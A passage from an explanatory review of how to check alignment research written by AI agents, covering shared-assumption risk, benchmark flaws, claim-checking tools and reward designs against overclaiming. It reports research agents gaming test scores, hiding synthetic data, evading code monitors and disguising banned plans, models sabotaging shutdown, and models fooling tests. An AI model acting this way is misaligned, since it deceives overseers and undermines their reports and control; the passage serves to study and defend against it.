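- for a safe model: 0.8^10 ≈ 0.107
- for an unsafe model: 0.9 × 0.4^10 + 0.1 × 0.8^10 ≈ 0.0108

The chance that the model is unsafe is 0.0108 / (0.0108 + 0.107), or about 9%. An assessor who read every result correctly but took the assumption for granted would have underestimated the risk by a factor of about 90.

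| Number of studies, all passed | Chance the model is unsafe if the assumption is certain | If the assumption has a 10% chance of being false, and unsafe models then pass as often as safe ones | If the assumption has a 10% chance of being false, and every model then always passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% | 36% |
| 3 | 11% | 18% | 22% |
| 5 | 3% | 11% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% | 34% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 9% | 48% |

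More studies of the same kind soon stop helping. In the third column, the risk never falls below about 9%, however many studies the agents run. In the last column, it eventually rises, because even a safe model should fail a study now and then, and a perfect record suggests that the studies can't detect anything. Testing the assumption itself would be far more useful. If a good experiment cut the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 1%, the risk after ten passes in the third column would drop to about 1%.

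In practice, nobody knows these probabilities, and some shared assumptions will go unnoticed. Papers by copies of the same model are especially likely to share assumptions. The August study shows how similar agents' work can be. There, 98% of the proposed methods for sycophancy used one published technique, and 95% of those for power seeking used the same general kind of training. Chen and colleagues also gave each agent in a team one of five different human ideas to start from, but the teams lost the extra variety within about 20 methods. This convergence did not visibly lower the scores, but it would matter if an assessor counted the resulting papers as separate pieces of evidence.

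Asking an agent to pick out the few most important papers would make the evidence easier to combine, but the assessor would depend on the agent's judgement. Bowkis and colleagues also mention Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that record which conclusions depend on which assumptions. Engineers have proposed these for safety cases in other fields. The networks make known dependencies explicit, but they can't include an assumption that nobody has recognised.

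### How far benchmarks solve the problem

Chen and colleagues can point out in reply to Bowkis and colleagues that their own study uses benchmarks chosen in advance to judge whether a method works, so an agent can't succeed by writing something that merely persuades a person. This is an advantage over the AI reviewers that score manuscripts. It also fits the more optimistic view in Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that much empirical alignment research resembles normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating.

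Even with benchmarks, people still have to make the hardest judgement, which is choosing the benchmarks and deciding what they measure. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, suggests that alignment may lack tasks on which researchers can safely observe the outcome they care about. A company that wants a model to program better can check whether the programs it writes run, but a similar trial of a possibly dangerous model would be unsafe. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that there may be no benchmark for a new or very rare failure.

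Agents can also improve a safety score in ways that make the model worse. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues had twelve agents work on ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The best method the researchers accepted scored 21.6. They rejected another that scored 48.0 because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Without that check, the headline result would have been more than twice as high, though part of the gain would have come from making the model less useful. The researchers had added the check in advance because refusal is an obvious shortcut, but they could not do the same for side effects they didn't foresee.

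A held-out benchmark doesn't fully solve this problem either, since it can share a flaw with the benchmarks used in development. For deception, the agents optimised scores on the MASK benchmark, and the held-out test was DeceptionBench. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) criticise both for measuring deception through role play. A model that states a falsehood because it was assigned a role may just be following instructions. If so, training could raise both scores by making the model worse at role play, and success on DeceptionBench would be weak evidence of honesty. The Petri audits are some evidence against this reading, since they use newly invented scenarios and also showed an improvement. But the improvement was smaller, and an AI judge decided what counted as deception.

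Gupta and colleagues also checked DeceptionBench by hand and found that 18% of the scenario prompts lacked the correct answers needed to tell whether the model was being deceptive, although its creators had reported that human judgements agreed with its scoring 97.1% of the time.

### Evidence in human-led alignment research

People built those benchmarks, and Gupta and colleagues mainly critique research done by people. They argue that many studies that describe AI failures in human terms, such as deception, scheming and self-preservation, claim more than their evidence supports. These overclaims usually exaggerate the danger, whereas a careless reading of the Anthropic studies would exaggerate safety.

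In one of their examples, models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down, even when the prompt told them to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but Rajamanoharan and Nanda later traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and the models' incentive to finish their task. The models did interfere with the shutdown, but the evidence didn't establish the motive.

Gupta and colleagues also ran experiments on emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave more generally. They scored the same model outputs with different AI judges and slightly different cut-offs, and the share of answers judged misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They then trained a small Llama model on harmless but unpopular opinions about aesthetics, and 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. A similar rate after training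 on harmful examples would therefore not show that their harmfulness caused the misalignment, because any sufficiently odd training data might have the same effect.

Another experiment tested probes, simple classifiers that other researchers had trained to detect deception from a model's internal activity. The probes often raised a false alarm when the model was being openly sarcastic or translating someone else's deceptive sentence. A safety assessment that relied on them might report deception where there was none, and the experiment doesn't show that the probes would catch a subtle lie.

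To prevent such overclaims, Gupta and colleagues propose that researchers match each claim to one of three kinds of evidence. For the invented team whose method reduced deceptive answers, the distinctions would look like this:

| Kind of evidence | Claim the team could make | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | "The model gave fewer deceptive answers on this test." | A clear definition and a reliable way to score the answers |
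| Functional | "The model misleads its users less." | Consistent results in realistic settings, normally with human participants |
| Causal | "The training weakened the mechanism that makes the model deceive." | Experiments that change the supposed cause and rule out other explanations |

The team's evidence is limited and entirely behavioural. Most of the August study's evidence is also behavioural, since it measures what models do on tests and in audits. Gupta and colleagues consider behavioural evidence enough to justify monitoring a model or investigating a problem further. But they would ask for causal evidence in a safety case that must hold in untested conditions, as an assessment of a much more capable model would have to.

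Strict standards could delay action on a serious risk. Companies and governments used calls for more evidence to delay regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels long after the harm was apparent. Gupta and colleagues accept that people sometimes have to act on weak evidence, and ask only that researchers describe it as weak. They also accept that early, exploratory studies are useful, provided researchers label them as exploratory. Neither concession weakens the case for accurate claims, though a policymaker may ignore a warning with many caveats.

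The critique also complicates Bowkis and colleagues' prediction that errors in automated research will be harder to find than errors in human research, because reviewers evidently miss serious problems in human research too. Gupta and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate weaknesses, so the examples don't show how common those weaknesses are, and Bowkis and colleagues offer no error rate for agents or people. To compare the two, someone would have to plant known errors in alignment papers by people and by agents, and count how many of each the reviewers miss.

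## Checking claims against the record of the work

An agent's execution record can run to thousands of files, and few reviewers will read them. Several research groups have therefore built software that compares a paper's claims with the evidence behind them. This software works best for numbers and is less reliable for conclusions stated in words. For some kinds of overclaim, nobody has tested whether it works.

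### From a sentence to a verdict

*FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang et al., 2026) describes a system that covers the whole process of checking a paper's claims. A language model first lists every verifiable claim in the paper and splits any claim whose parts need different evidence. Separate agents then look for evidence suited to each type of claim. They search earlier publications to check novelty, redo derivations to check theorems, and read the code to check descriptions of the method. If only a new run can settle the question, another agent runs the paper's code.

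The system then compares the claim with the evidence. A new run counts as evidence only if it uses the same dataset, metric and model as the claim. The system also checks whether the conclusion is broader than the results. One paper about generating 3D city scenes credited a language-model component with the largest contribution to image quality. Removing that component worsened the error score by 4.49, but removing the component that improved textures worsened it by 15.38. Both numbers were in the paper, so checking the numbers alone would not have revealed the problem.

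Finally, each claim gets one of four labels. "Supported" and "flawed" are for clear cases, "questioned" is for doubts the authors might be able to resolve, and "unverified" means there isn't enough evidence. The system leaves any recommendation to accept or reject the paper to a human reviewer. A language model judges each piece of evidence, but a program with fixed rules assigns the label. When Yue and colleagues let the model apply the same rules itself, it labelled 12.4% of the faulty claims as supported, compared with 6.8% for the program.

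OpenAI's coding agent Codex, given the same instructions as FactReview, labelled 15.3% of the faulty claims as supported, which was a higher error rate than FactReview's. But Codex also recognised slightly more of the sound claims (81.7% compared with 77.6%). In a separate study, master's and PhD students found 9.4 problems per paper in 25 minutes with FactReview's reports, and 5.6 in 96 minutes without them. These results may overstate FactReview's performance, because the annotators who compiled the list of true claims started from claims that its own software had extracted, although they corrected the list and added missing ones. Running the code produced valid evidence for at least one claim in only eight of the 28 papers that had code.

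### Detection with and without the logs

Published code rarely shows how many experiments someone tried. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested how much an agent's complete logs help an auditor. They looked for four faults: choosing favourable benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, choosing metrics that make the result look better, and running many experiments but reporting only the best. They studied two open-source research agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on a task invented so that the underlying models could not have seen it in training, which used sequences of coloured shapes.

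The clearest fault was choosing experiments by their test scores. Luo and colleagues took sets of five finished experiments and swapped the test scores so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that experiment before the swap, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. The AI Scientist v2 also took 47% of its benchmarks from the easiest of five levels when it could see the best published scores, compared with 18% when those scores were hidden.

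Luo and colleagues found no sign that either agent looked at the test data during training or deliberately picked flattering metrics. But both sometimes replaced the dataset they had been given with synthetic data or a small part of the original, and did not always disclose this in their papers. In three runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy on a task where the researchers had corrupted 20% or 30% of the test labels. On the real test data, even a perfect method would have scored about 80% or 70%.

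The researchers then asked a language model to detect the four faults. For each fault they used 200 projects, half of which had it.

| Material given to the auditor | Correct verdicts | Faulty projects detected | Sound projects wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper alone | 51% | 47% | 44% |
| Paper, logs and code | 74% | 78% | 30% |

With the paper alone, the auditor did no better than chance. The logs and code helped a lot, but a false alarm rate of 30% is still too high for an auditor whose verdicts nobody checks. If only ten papers in a hundred had a given fault, the auditor would flag about eight of them and 27 of the other 90, so about three-quarters of its flags would be wrong. The auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025, and a current model would probably do better. The researchers also inserted some of the faults by hand, and those may be easier or harder to find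 than the ones agents produce.

Shah presented the work at the World Conferences on Research Integrity in May 2026, and the claim became stronger in the coverage. A notice from Library Learning Space (2026) lists "making up data" among the agents' misdeeds. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* reports that the agents fabricated results when experiments went badly. The preprint supports the narrower claim that the agents used synthetic or partial data without always disclosing it, though Shah may have shown newer results in the talk. Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, told reporters that the core findings were "worth taking seriously".

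### Finding where a number came from

Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that searching an agent's files for a number fails as a way to check it, because most wrong numbers are in the files too. They labelled 256 numbers by hand from 18 papers in the *Into the Unknown* benchmark. Forty-five were settings rather than results. Of the remaining 211, 158 matched the result the paper described and 53 did not.

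Of those 53 unsupported numbers, 47 came from a different experiment, metric or run. The share is about four in five after adjusting for how the researchers drew the sample. One paper gave 0.9992 as the fidelity of its proposed method, but the value belonged to the baseline. Another reported an overhead factor of 1.57, but that value appeared in the files only as the duration of a step in seconds. The researchers could not find the other six numbers at all, but they don't call these fabricated. Some were quoted from earlier literature.

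A check that searches the result files for each reported value accepted 87% of the unsupported numbers in one sample and 95% in another. Large result files contain so many numbers that nearly any value will match something. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues slightly altered the reported numbers to make them certainly wrong, 88% of the altered values still matched an entry.

Their own checker also looks at the words around each number. It collects every entry in the result files that rounds to the reported value, leaving out the paper itself, the agent's notes and large blocks of raw data. It then compares the words near the number in the paper with the words that label the entry:

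score = shared words / (√(distinct words in both texts) × √(words in the paper's text))

In one paper, an agent reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749. The files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", and this match scored 0.38, above the checker's threshold of 0.12. In another paper, the reported result of 0.1000 matched 24 entries, but the highest-scoring one was a configuration setting at 0.11, so the checker did not certify the number.

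A number can also score high by chance when a file contains many similar numbers with similar labels. The checker therefore repeats the search with up to ten decoys, which are values slightly different from the reported one. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The checker certifies a number only if it scores higher than every decoy.

The two tests guard against different errors. Comparing the words raised the share of accepted numbers that were supported to 92%, from 77%. The decoys did not improve this figure, but they cut the share of deliberately wrong values that the checker certified to 1.3%, from 18.9%. The decoys would therefore matter most if an agent invented a number that happened to match something in its files.

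The checker can still mistake one result for a closely related one. In the invented deception study, the team reported that "deceptive answers on the test questions fell" to 11%, but the 11% came from the training questions. Suppose its label in the file is "train_deceptive_answers". Without words such as "on" and "the", the sentence has five words and the label has three, and they share two. The score is 2 / (√6 × √5), or about 0.37, three times the threshold. The checker would certify the wrong number unless a decoy also matched well.

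### How far to trust the checker

Across all the labelled data, the checker certified 85 numbers, and human annotators judged 78 of them supported (92%, with a 95% confidence interval of 84% to 97%). This figure is more credible because the researchers fixed the certification rules before labelling anything. On papers held out until the end, 27 of 29 certified numbers were supported. Two annotators separately labelled part of that final sample, and their labels matched 94% of the time after one of them revised four that broke the written rules.

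This precision reduces coverage, and the checker certified only about 23% of the results in the final sample. To see whether a language model could do better, Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same text and the same three best-matching entries that the annotators saw. They compared the methods on 129 numbers that they had not used to tune any method.

| Method | Supported numbers accepted, of 94 | Unsupported numbers accepted, of 35 |
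|---|---|---|
| Search for the value | 94 | 33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91 | 11 |
| Checker | 51 | 6 |
| Both the checker and Claude | 51 | 1 |

Claude recognised nearly all the supported numbers but also accepted many misattributed ones. Across the 211 results, it accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, while the checker accepted seven. A number that both accept is very likely to be right.

Treating an uncertified number as false would be a serious mistake. Of 100 results, about 77 would remain uncertified. In the final sample, 57% of the uncertified numbers were supported, so calling all 77 false would wrongly reject about 44 supported numbers along with 33 unsupported ones. At the earlier sample's rate of 72%, about 55 of the 77 would be supported.

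A language model could narrow down the 77 uncertified numbers before a person looks at them. Among the uncertified numbers in the comparison, Claude accepted 40 of 43 supported ones and 10 of 29 unsupported ones. At those rates, it would accept about 41 of the 44 sound numbers and 11 of the 33 bad ones. A person would then have about 25 numbers to check, 22 of them bad. The 11 bad numbers that Claude accepted would go unchecked, so it would be better for a person to check every uncertified number when the result matters to a safety decision.

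Alfaqeeh and colleagues also ran the checker on 99 of the benchmark's 135 papers. It certified 76% of the numbers in papers by GPT-6 Astra and 63% of those by GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. The researchers attribute this gap to how traceable the numbers are rather than to how easily the checker can read the files. Their evidence is that the checker certified about half of the numbers they had labelled as supported, both for GPT-5.6 Sol and for the other agents. But they had drawn about 40% of each paper's sample from certified numbers, which makes these rates more similar.

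The checker also can't have recognised the same share of supported numbers in every agent's papers. Its average was only a third, yet it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's. That agent's files must be easier to match, perhaps because the labels are more descriptive, so the gap probably exaggerates the difference in accuracy.

Claude Opus 5.5's low figure of 14% is still worth investigating. The benchmark's judge rated this agent's integrity about as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but it applied only two or three criteria about traceable numbers to each paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that the agent reports its headline numbers correctly and is less careful with the rest. They treat this as a hypothesis because confirming it would require labeling many more of the agent's numbers.

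### When two judges disagree

A judge that reads the whole submission can assess claims that contain no numbers, but the verdict depends on the judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 as a second judge for 30 papers, and it passed twice as many as GPT-6 Astra. It passed seven that GPT-6 Astra had failed and failed one that GPT-6 Astra had passed.

The two judges gave the same answer on 81% of the individual integrity criteria. This overstates their agreement, because papers meet most criteria and two judges would often agree by chance. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.38. Random variation doesn't explain their disagreements, since each judge nearly always gave the same verdicts when it graded a paper again.

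Claude was most lenient towards papers by Anthropic's agents. The share of criteria it failed them on was 8.6 percentage points lower than GPT-6 Astra's, compared with gaps of 2.2 points for papers by OpenAI's agents and 3.8 for those by the open-weight models. This could be favouritism, but with 30 papers it could also be chance. The software and file access also differed between the two set-ups, so the model may not be the only cause.

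### Running the code again

Reproducing a paper's numbers doesn't show that the paper describes its method correctly. *Beyond the Text* examined 96 projects by research agents that came with a report and usable code, and reproduced the reported numbers in 33 of them. In eight of those 33, the code contradicted the report. In another project, an agent credited an improvement to one statistical technique when the code used a different one.

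*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) explains that a tool's verdict concerns what it ran, such as a script or a formal proof, and the author's claim may be about something else. For example, if a proof checker accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms but may differ from the theorem in the paper. An AI system that keeps revising its formal version until the checker accepts it may end up proving something easier.

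ReAgent, the auditing system in *Beyond the Text*, reads the code as well as running it. It identified 23 of the 28 projects whose code contradicted the report, and wrongly flagged 16 of the 68 sound ones. For comparison, the researchers adapted Luo and colleagues' auditor. It caught all 28 but was right about only 31% of the projects overall, so it must have flagged 66 of the 68 sound ones. That auditor was built to find other faults, so the comparison is somewhat unfair, but it shows why a detection rate means little without the number of false alarms.

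ReAgent also separates a result that contradicts the report from a run that could not be completed. In one project, an agent had reported an image quality score of 32.24, and the rerun gave 30.66. ReAgent labelled the case "blocked" rather than "mismatched" because the file that should have contained the trained model was a web page saved under the wrong name. The researchers had to leave out 92 of the original 188 projects, mostly because a dataset or a trained model was missing.

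### Claims in words

A report's conclusion can be too strong even when its numbers are correct and the code matches the report. Early software for detecting this compared two texts about the same finding. *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases* (Wright and Augenstein, 2021) used pairs of abstracts and press releases. Experts had labelled the main claim in each text as no relationship, a correlation, a possible cause or a definite cause. A press release counted as exaggerated if its claim was stronger than the abstract's, and 144 of the 663 press releases were exaggerated.

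Their best system reached a macro-F1 score of about 61 out of 100. An F1 score combines the share of a system's detections that are right with the share of true cases it detects, and the macro version averages this over all labels. The system had the most trouble with direct statements of cause, which are probably the most important to get right. Today's models are far more capable, but this method treats the abstract as the standard, so even a perfect model could not use it to find overclaims in the abstract itself.

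Software for detecting spin in clinical trials has a clearer standard to check against, which is the trial's primary outcome. Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026), in *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, tested whether small open models could tell if a reported outcome matched the planned one. A trial might plan to measure "pain severity and knee range of motion" but report only "pain". Three models voting together reached an F1 score of 0.78 at recognising matching outcomes. Older models with specialised training had reported scores of 0.87 to 0.90, though on a slightly easier version of the data. Ajdovec and colleagues also list unjustified causal wording and extrapolation to other patients as kinds of spin, but they did not test whether the models could detect them.

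The closest thing to a general overclaim detector is the system by James and colleagues, which compares each claim in a paper's abstract and introduction with the evidence in the rest of the paper. They tested it on several versions of one claim about how a model's internal representations move during training, with the same evidence each time. The system rated overstatement from 0 to 1. It gave 0.1 to a version that began "our observations suggest", 0.6 to one that called the movement "consistent" and added an extra benefit, and 0.85 to one that used the words "formally prove".

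These scores are in a sensible order, but the wider evidence is weaker. Eight language models, partly guided by reviewers' comments, produced the reference scores for 10,641 claims. The best detector's agreement with these scores was 0.58, where 1 is perfect. Only two people checked the reference scores, on 30 claims each, and their agreement with the models was 0.62. The detector also treats the tables in the paper it is checking as evidence, so a misattributed number could make an overclaim look well supported. James and colleagues recommend treating a high score as a reason for a person to look more closely, not as a reason to reject the paper.

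Other tests suggest that AI systems struggle to connect claims with evidence. *Peerify* (2026) gave models a reviewer's statement about a paper and asked whether the paper supported it, partly supported it, contradicted it or left it open. On the sets of statements that could be settled from the manuscript itself, the best macro-F1 scores were only 0.45 to 0.50, though most of the models were small. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) reviews several similar benchmarks. In one of them, SPOT, models missed many significant errors in published manuscripts and reported many that weren't there. In another, REPRO-Bench, agents often failed to judge correctly whether a paper matched the data and code released with it.

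*PaperCritic* (2026) trains AI reviewers to judge whether a paper is sound. Its labelling guide counts overclaiming and unsupported extrapolation as soundness problems, but not complaints purely about wording. *Science or Slop?* (2026) pairs complete AI-written papers with human papers on the same problem, so that researchers can study how claims relate to evidence across a whole paper, not just in single passages.

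Counting promotional words is a poor substitute for checking claims against the record of the work. Batalo, Shimomoto and Millar (2025), in *Hype or not?*, had three researchers read 550 sentences from grant abstracts, each with an adjective that can express novelty. They judged "groundbreaking" promotional every time, but "novel" only 36% of the time and "first" 34%, so a program that flagged every "novel" would be wrong in nearly two out of three cases. The readers initially disagreed about 119 sentences, so even deciding whether a word is hype takes judgement. Batalo and colleagues treat exaggerated certainty and causal wording as a separate problem, which their hype detectors were not built to find.

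### Overclaims that no tested tool covers

Detectors for numbers and causal wording have measured error rates, but there is no comparable figure for checking the scope of a conclusion. FactReview checks scope, and the score by James and colleagues partly covers it, but the main results of both combine scope with other problems. A tool could do well on these tests and still miss most conclusions that generalize from one small model to all language models.

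Inflated effect sizes have had even less attention. A checker can confirm that deceptive answers fell from 30% to 24%, but no tested tool measures whether a word like "substantially" suits a drop of that size. No one has shown that a tool can reliably catch wrong explanations of correct results, like the ones Eulig found in the light-detector experiments.

Checking claims against the record can also miss overstated negative results. *meta-pipe* (2026), a system that writes reviews of medical trials, scans its own text for 12 patterns of overclaiming. One is treating a lack of evidence as evidence of no effect, as in "no difference in mortality was found" after two trials with 200 patients. A rule can flag the phrase, but someone still has to work out whether the trials were large enough to detect a difference. Likewise, when a safety test finds no deception, someone has to work out whether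 the test could have detected it.

The most important gap for alignment is the inference from a benchmark score to a property such as honesty. An auditor can't check that inference by tracing numbers or rerunning code. The labelling guide for *PaperCritic* includes objections that a measure may not fit the concept it is named after, but a tool that learns to raise this objection may still raise it wrongly. Researchers could find where each tool fails by planting overclaims, provided that they exaggerated only one thing at a time, such as the scope, the effect size or the cause, and also counted false alarms.

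## Making overclaiming costly for the AI that writes

Human scientists who overstate their results risk their reputations. A language model has no reputation to lose, so catching its overclaims changes its behavior only if developers lower its reward in training or stop using drafts that contain overclaims and agents that produce them. Whether this works depends on how often developers catch overclaims and how heavily they penalize them.

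### When an overclaim pays

Suppose an overclaim gains g points of reward over an accurate write-up if nobody detects it, and loses L points if someone does. With a detection rate of p, the average gain is:

(1 − p) × g − p × L

Overclaiming lowers the model's average reward only if pL exceeds (1 − p)g, where p is the detection rate, L is the penalty when overclaiming is detected, and g is the gain when it isn't. The penalty must be more than nine times the gain at a detection rate of 10%, more than three times the gain at 25%, and more than the gain at 50%. The model doesn't need to calculate this, because training makes behavior that earns more reward on average more common.

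*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a quiz from Kalai and colleagues that uses the same arithmetic. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points, and declining to answer earns nothing. Answering then makes sense only if the chance of being right is above t. With t at 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, the same ratio of penalty to reward as for an overclaim with a 75% chance of escaping detection.

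Detectors also flag accurate papers, which weakens the incentive because an honest writer sometimes pays the penalty too. With a false alarm rate of f, the penalty works only if:

(p − f) × L > (1 − p) × g

The auditor that Luo and colleagues tested caught 78% of faulty projects and flagged 30% of sound ones when it had the logs and code. At those rates, a penalty of about half the gain would be enough to deter overclaiming. When the auditor had only the paper, it did no better than chance. No penalty works if a detector flags accurate papers as often as overstated ones.

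Developers can also reduce g, for instance by giving no credit for an unsupported claim of success. The main tools affect different parts of the inequality, and most of the evidence for them comes from outside automated research.

| Tool | What it changes | Evidence from research agents |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing the description of a method before the results, and comparing it with the code | Raises p | In use in one large study, without a comparison group |
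| Accepting a study before anyone knows the results | Lowers g | None, only from human researchers |
| Scoring stated confidence | Raises L for confident errors | None, only from models answering questions |
| Rewarding a separate, honest account of what went wrong | Raises p | None, only from general tests of a model |
| Failing or capping a paper with an unsupported main claim | Raises L | Used to grade agents, but not to train them |
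| Writing the paper only from claims with checked evidence | Removes some overclaims before anyone reads them | Tested on two benchmarks |

### Commitments before the results

In their August 2026 study of ten alignment failures, Chen and colleagues required every agent to describe its method in a "mini-paper" before testing it. The mini-paper contained the motivation, related work, training objective, data and settings, but no results. They froze each mini-paper before training and attached it unchanged to the score, so the agent could not invent a better rationale afterwards.

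One mini-paper proposed to reduce sycophancy by training a model on pairs of replies to a user's objection, one that kept the original answer and one that gave in. The agent wrote that it expected the effect to transfer to questions the model had not seen, so if the transfer had failed, it could not have claimed that it was only aiming at the training questions. But it did not say how large an improvement would count as success, so it could still have described almost any gain as confirmation.

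Two monitors read each method's code before training. One rejected methods that used benchmark data or text from stronger models. The other compared the code with the mini-paper and rejected the method if the two differed materially, or if the paper left out something a reader would need to repeat the run. This comparison targets mismatches between a paper and its code, one of the frequent failures described in *Into the Unknown*. If the agent edited the code after approval, it had to apply again. A separate program then scored the trained model and returned only summary figures, and file permissions blocked the agent from accessing the held-out data.

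Some agents tried to get around the monitors. In ten of the 39 confirmed cases of cheating, the agent used training data that copied a benchmark's format and tried to evade the monitor. In another eight, it disguised a banned plan. One agent wrote that it could defend such a plan as "a generic pressure pattern" if it varied the wording enough. None of these attempts reached the top three on a leaderboard. However, the monitor ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it may share their blind spots.

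The mini-papers did not prevent the most common form of cheating, resubmitting an unchanged method for a luckier score, because the description was accurate and the code was the same each time. A complete list of attempts, which the leaderboard provided, exposes this. Chen and colleagues report how scores changed when they removed the agents' shared forum, the literature review or internet access, but they describe no run without mini-papers. The study therefore shows that such a system can handle 1,601 methods, but it does not show how many misleading descriptions the system prevented.

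Registered reports in human science apply a stricter version of the same idea. A journal reviews the question and the method, and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Some of this gap may arise because researchers choose registered reports for hypotheses they doubt.

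Ordinary preregistration, where researchers register a plan but the journal still decides whether to publish after seeing the results, has a weaker record. Comparisons in psychology are mixed on whether it lowers the share of positive results at all. The AI agents' mini-papers are closer to preregistration than to registered reports, because the agents still had to reach a high score to top the leaderboard, so the reward for an impressive result was unchanged. To copy registered reports, a developer would have to reward an agent for a good plan and a faithful account of what happened, whatever the outcome. Nobody seems to have tried this with research agents.

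Freezing the method also does not limit the conclusions that people or agents draw later. The mini-papers did not cover what the results meant, and Anthropic's public summary of the August study overstated it, for example by claiming that the methods did not degrade capabilities. The invented team from the first section could address this by writing its conclusions in advance. It might commit to writing "the method reduced deceptive answers in this model" only if the held-out score improves by at least five points on average over five seeds, and "we found no reliable effect" otherwise. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) offers a template for recording such plans and asks conferences, journals and funders to make preregistration standard. The template is for experiments whose subjects are AI agents, which would include many alignment studies, but the paper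 does not test it.

### Scoring stated confidence

If an agent has to attach a probability to each claim, a developer can reward it for getting the probability right. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim holds up and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an agent says it is 95% sure of claims that hold up 70% of the time. Its average cost is:

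0.7 × (1 − 0.95)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.95)² ≈ 0.27

If an agent has a 70% chance of being right and says 70%, its expected squared-error penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. Any other number gives a higher expected penalty, so the agent does best by stating its true chance of being right. The score also penalises excessive caution, because saying 45% gives the same expected penalty as saying 95%, about 0.27.

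However, the Brier score penalises small exaggerations only slightly. The expected penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, so an agent that believes 70% but says 75% loses only 0.0025 points on average. If a reviewer who likes confident writing also gives 0.02 points for every ten percentage points of stated confidence, the agent does best by saying 80%. Adding a Brier penalty to a reward that favours bold claims will therefore reduce overconfidence but not remove it.

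A model trained only on the Brier score can cheat by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, which costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, solve this by adding one point for a correct answer:

reward = 1 if correct, 0 if wrong − (stated confidence − 1 if correct, 0 if wrong)²

If the model states its confidence honestly, an answer with a chance p of being right scores p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. An answer with a 70% chance of being right scores 0.49, one with a 40% chance scores 0.16, and a deliberately wrong one scores zero. The model therefore does best by finding the best answer it can and being honest about its chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove this, both for this score and for other ways of scoring confidence whose penalties have a limit.

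They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of those paragraphs so that the model often lacked information it needed. After ordinary training for correctness, the model's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 37 percentage points on average. With the combined reward, the gap was 3 points and accuracy was almost unchanged (62.1%, compared with 63.0%). The benefit carried over only partly to six other sets of questions, where the average gap was 21 points, compared with 46 after ordinary training and 40 before either kind of training.

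The two parts of the reward need careful balancing. Tan and colleagues doubled the weight of the Brier penalty, so an answer with a 40% chance of being right scores 0.4 − 2 × 0.24, or −0.08, on average. A deliberate error at 0% confidence scores 0, which is better. Their 3-billion-parameter model learned to give up on the questions it was least likely to get right. In a similar dataset, accuracy fell from 21% to under 10% on the hard questions and from 63% to 53% on the easy ones. With the Brier score alone as the reward, accuracy fell to almost zero. A research agent might respond to the same pressure by choosing experiments with obvious results.

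Other papers address narrower problems with these rewards. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proposes training the stated confidence separately from the answer, so that improving one doesn't disturb the other. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a model learns only from the confidence values it already produces. If it nearly always says 95%, training has few examples of "60%" to reward. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) gives a way to check, before training, whether a reward will teach a model to make claims it can't support, and a training schedule that avoids this. Its experiments used small models on an artificial task, code and school mathematics, and it says larger models and open-ended tasks remain untested.

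All of this research scores short answers that a computer can mark as right or wrong. A research paper contains dozens of claims, and most have no known correct answer to check against. The reward also applies only to the number, not the prose around it, so an agent could state 60% in a table and write "we demonstrate" in the abstract. A developer would need a judge to check that the wording matches the number, and that judge could also make mistakes.

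### Rewarding admission

A different approach lets the model overclaim in its main answer, then rewards it for admitting this. OpenAI introduced this method, called confessions, in December 2025. After answering, the model writes a second text covering what a good answer should have done, whether its own answer did those things, and where it was unsure. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting to cheating doesn't reduce the reward for the main answer.

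*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) argues that honesty should be the easiest way to earn this second reward. Suppose a model facing a hard programming task has a 10% chance of solving it and a 50% chance of fooling the tests. Training will favour fooling the tests. But the model can easily explain how it fooled them, and the judge can easily check that explanation. Even if a false confession would fool the judge half the time, an honest one earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time.

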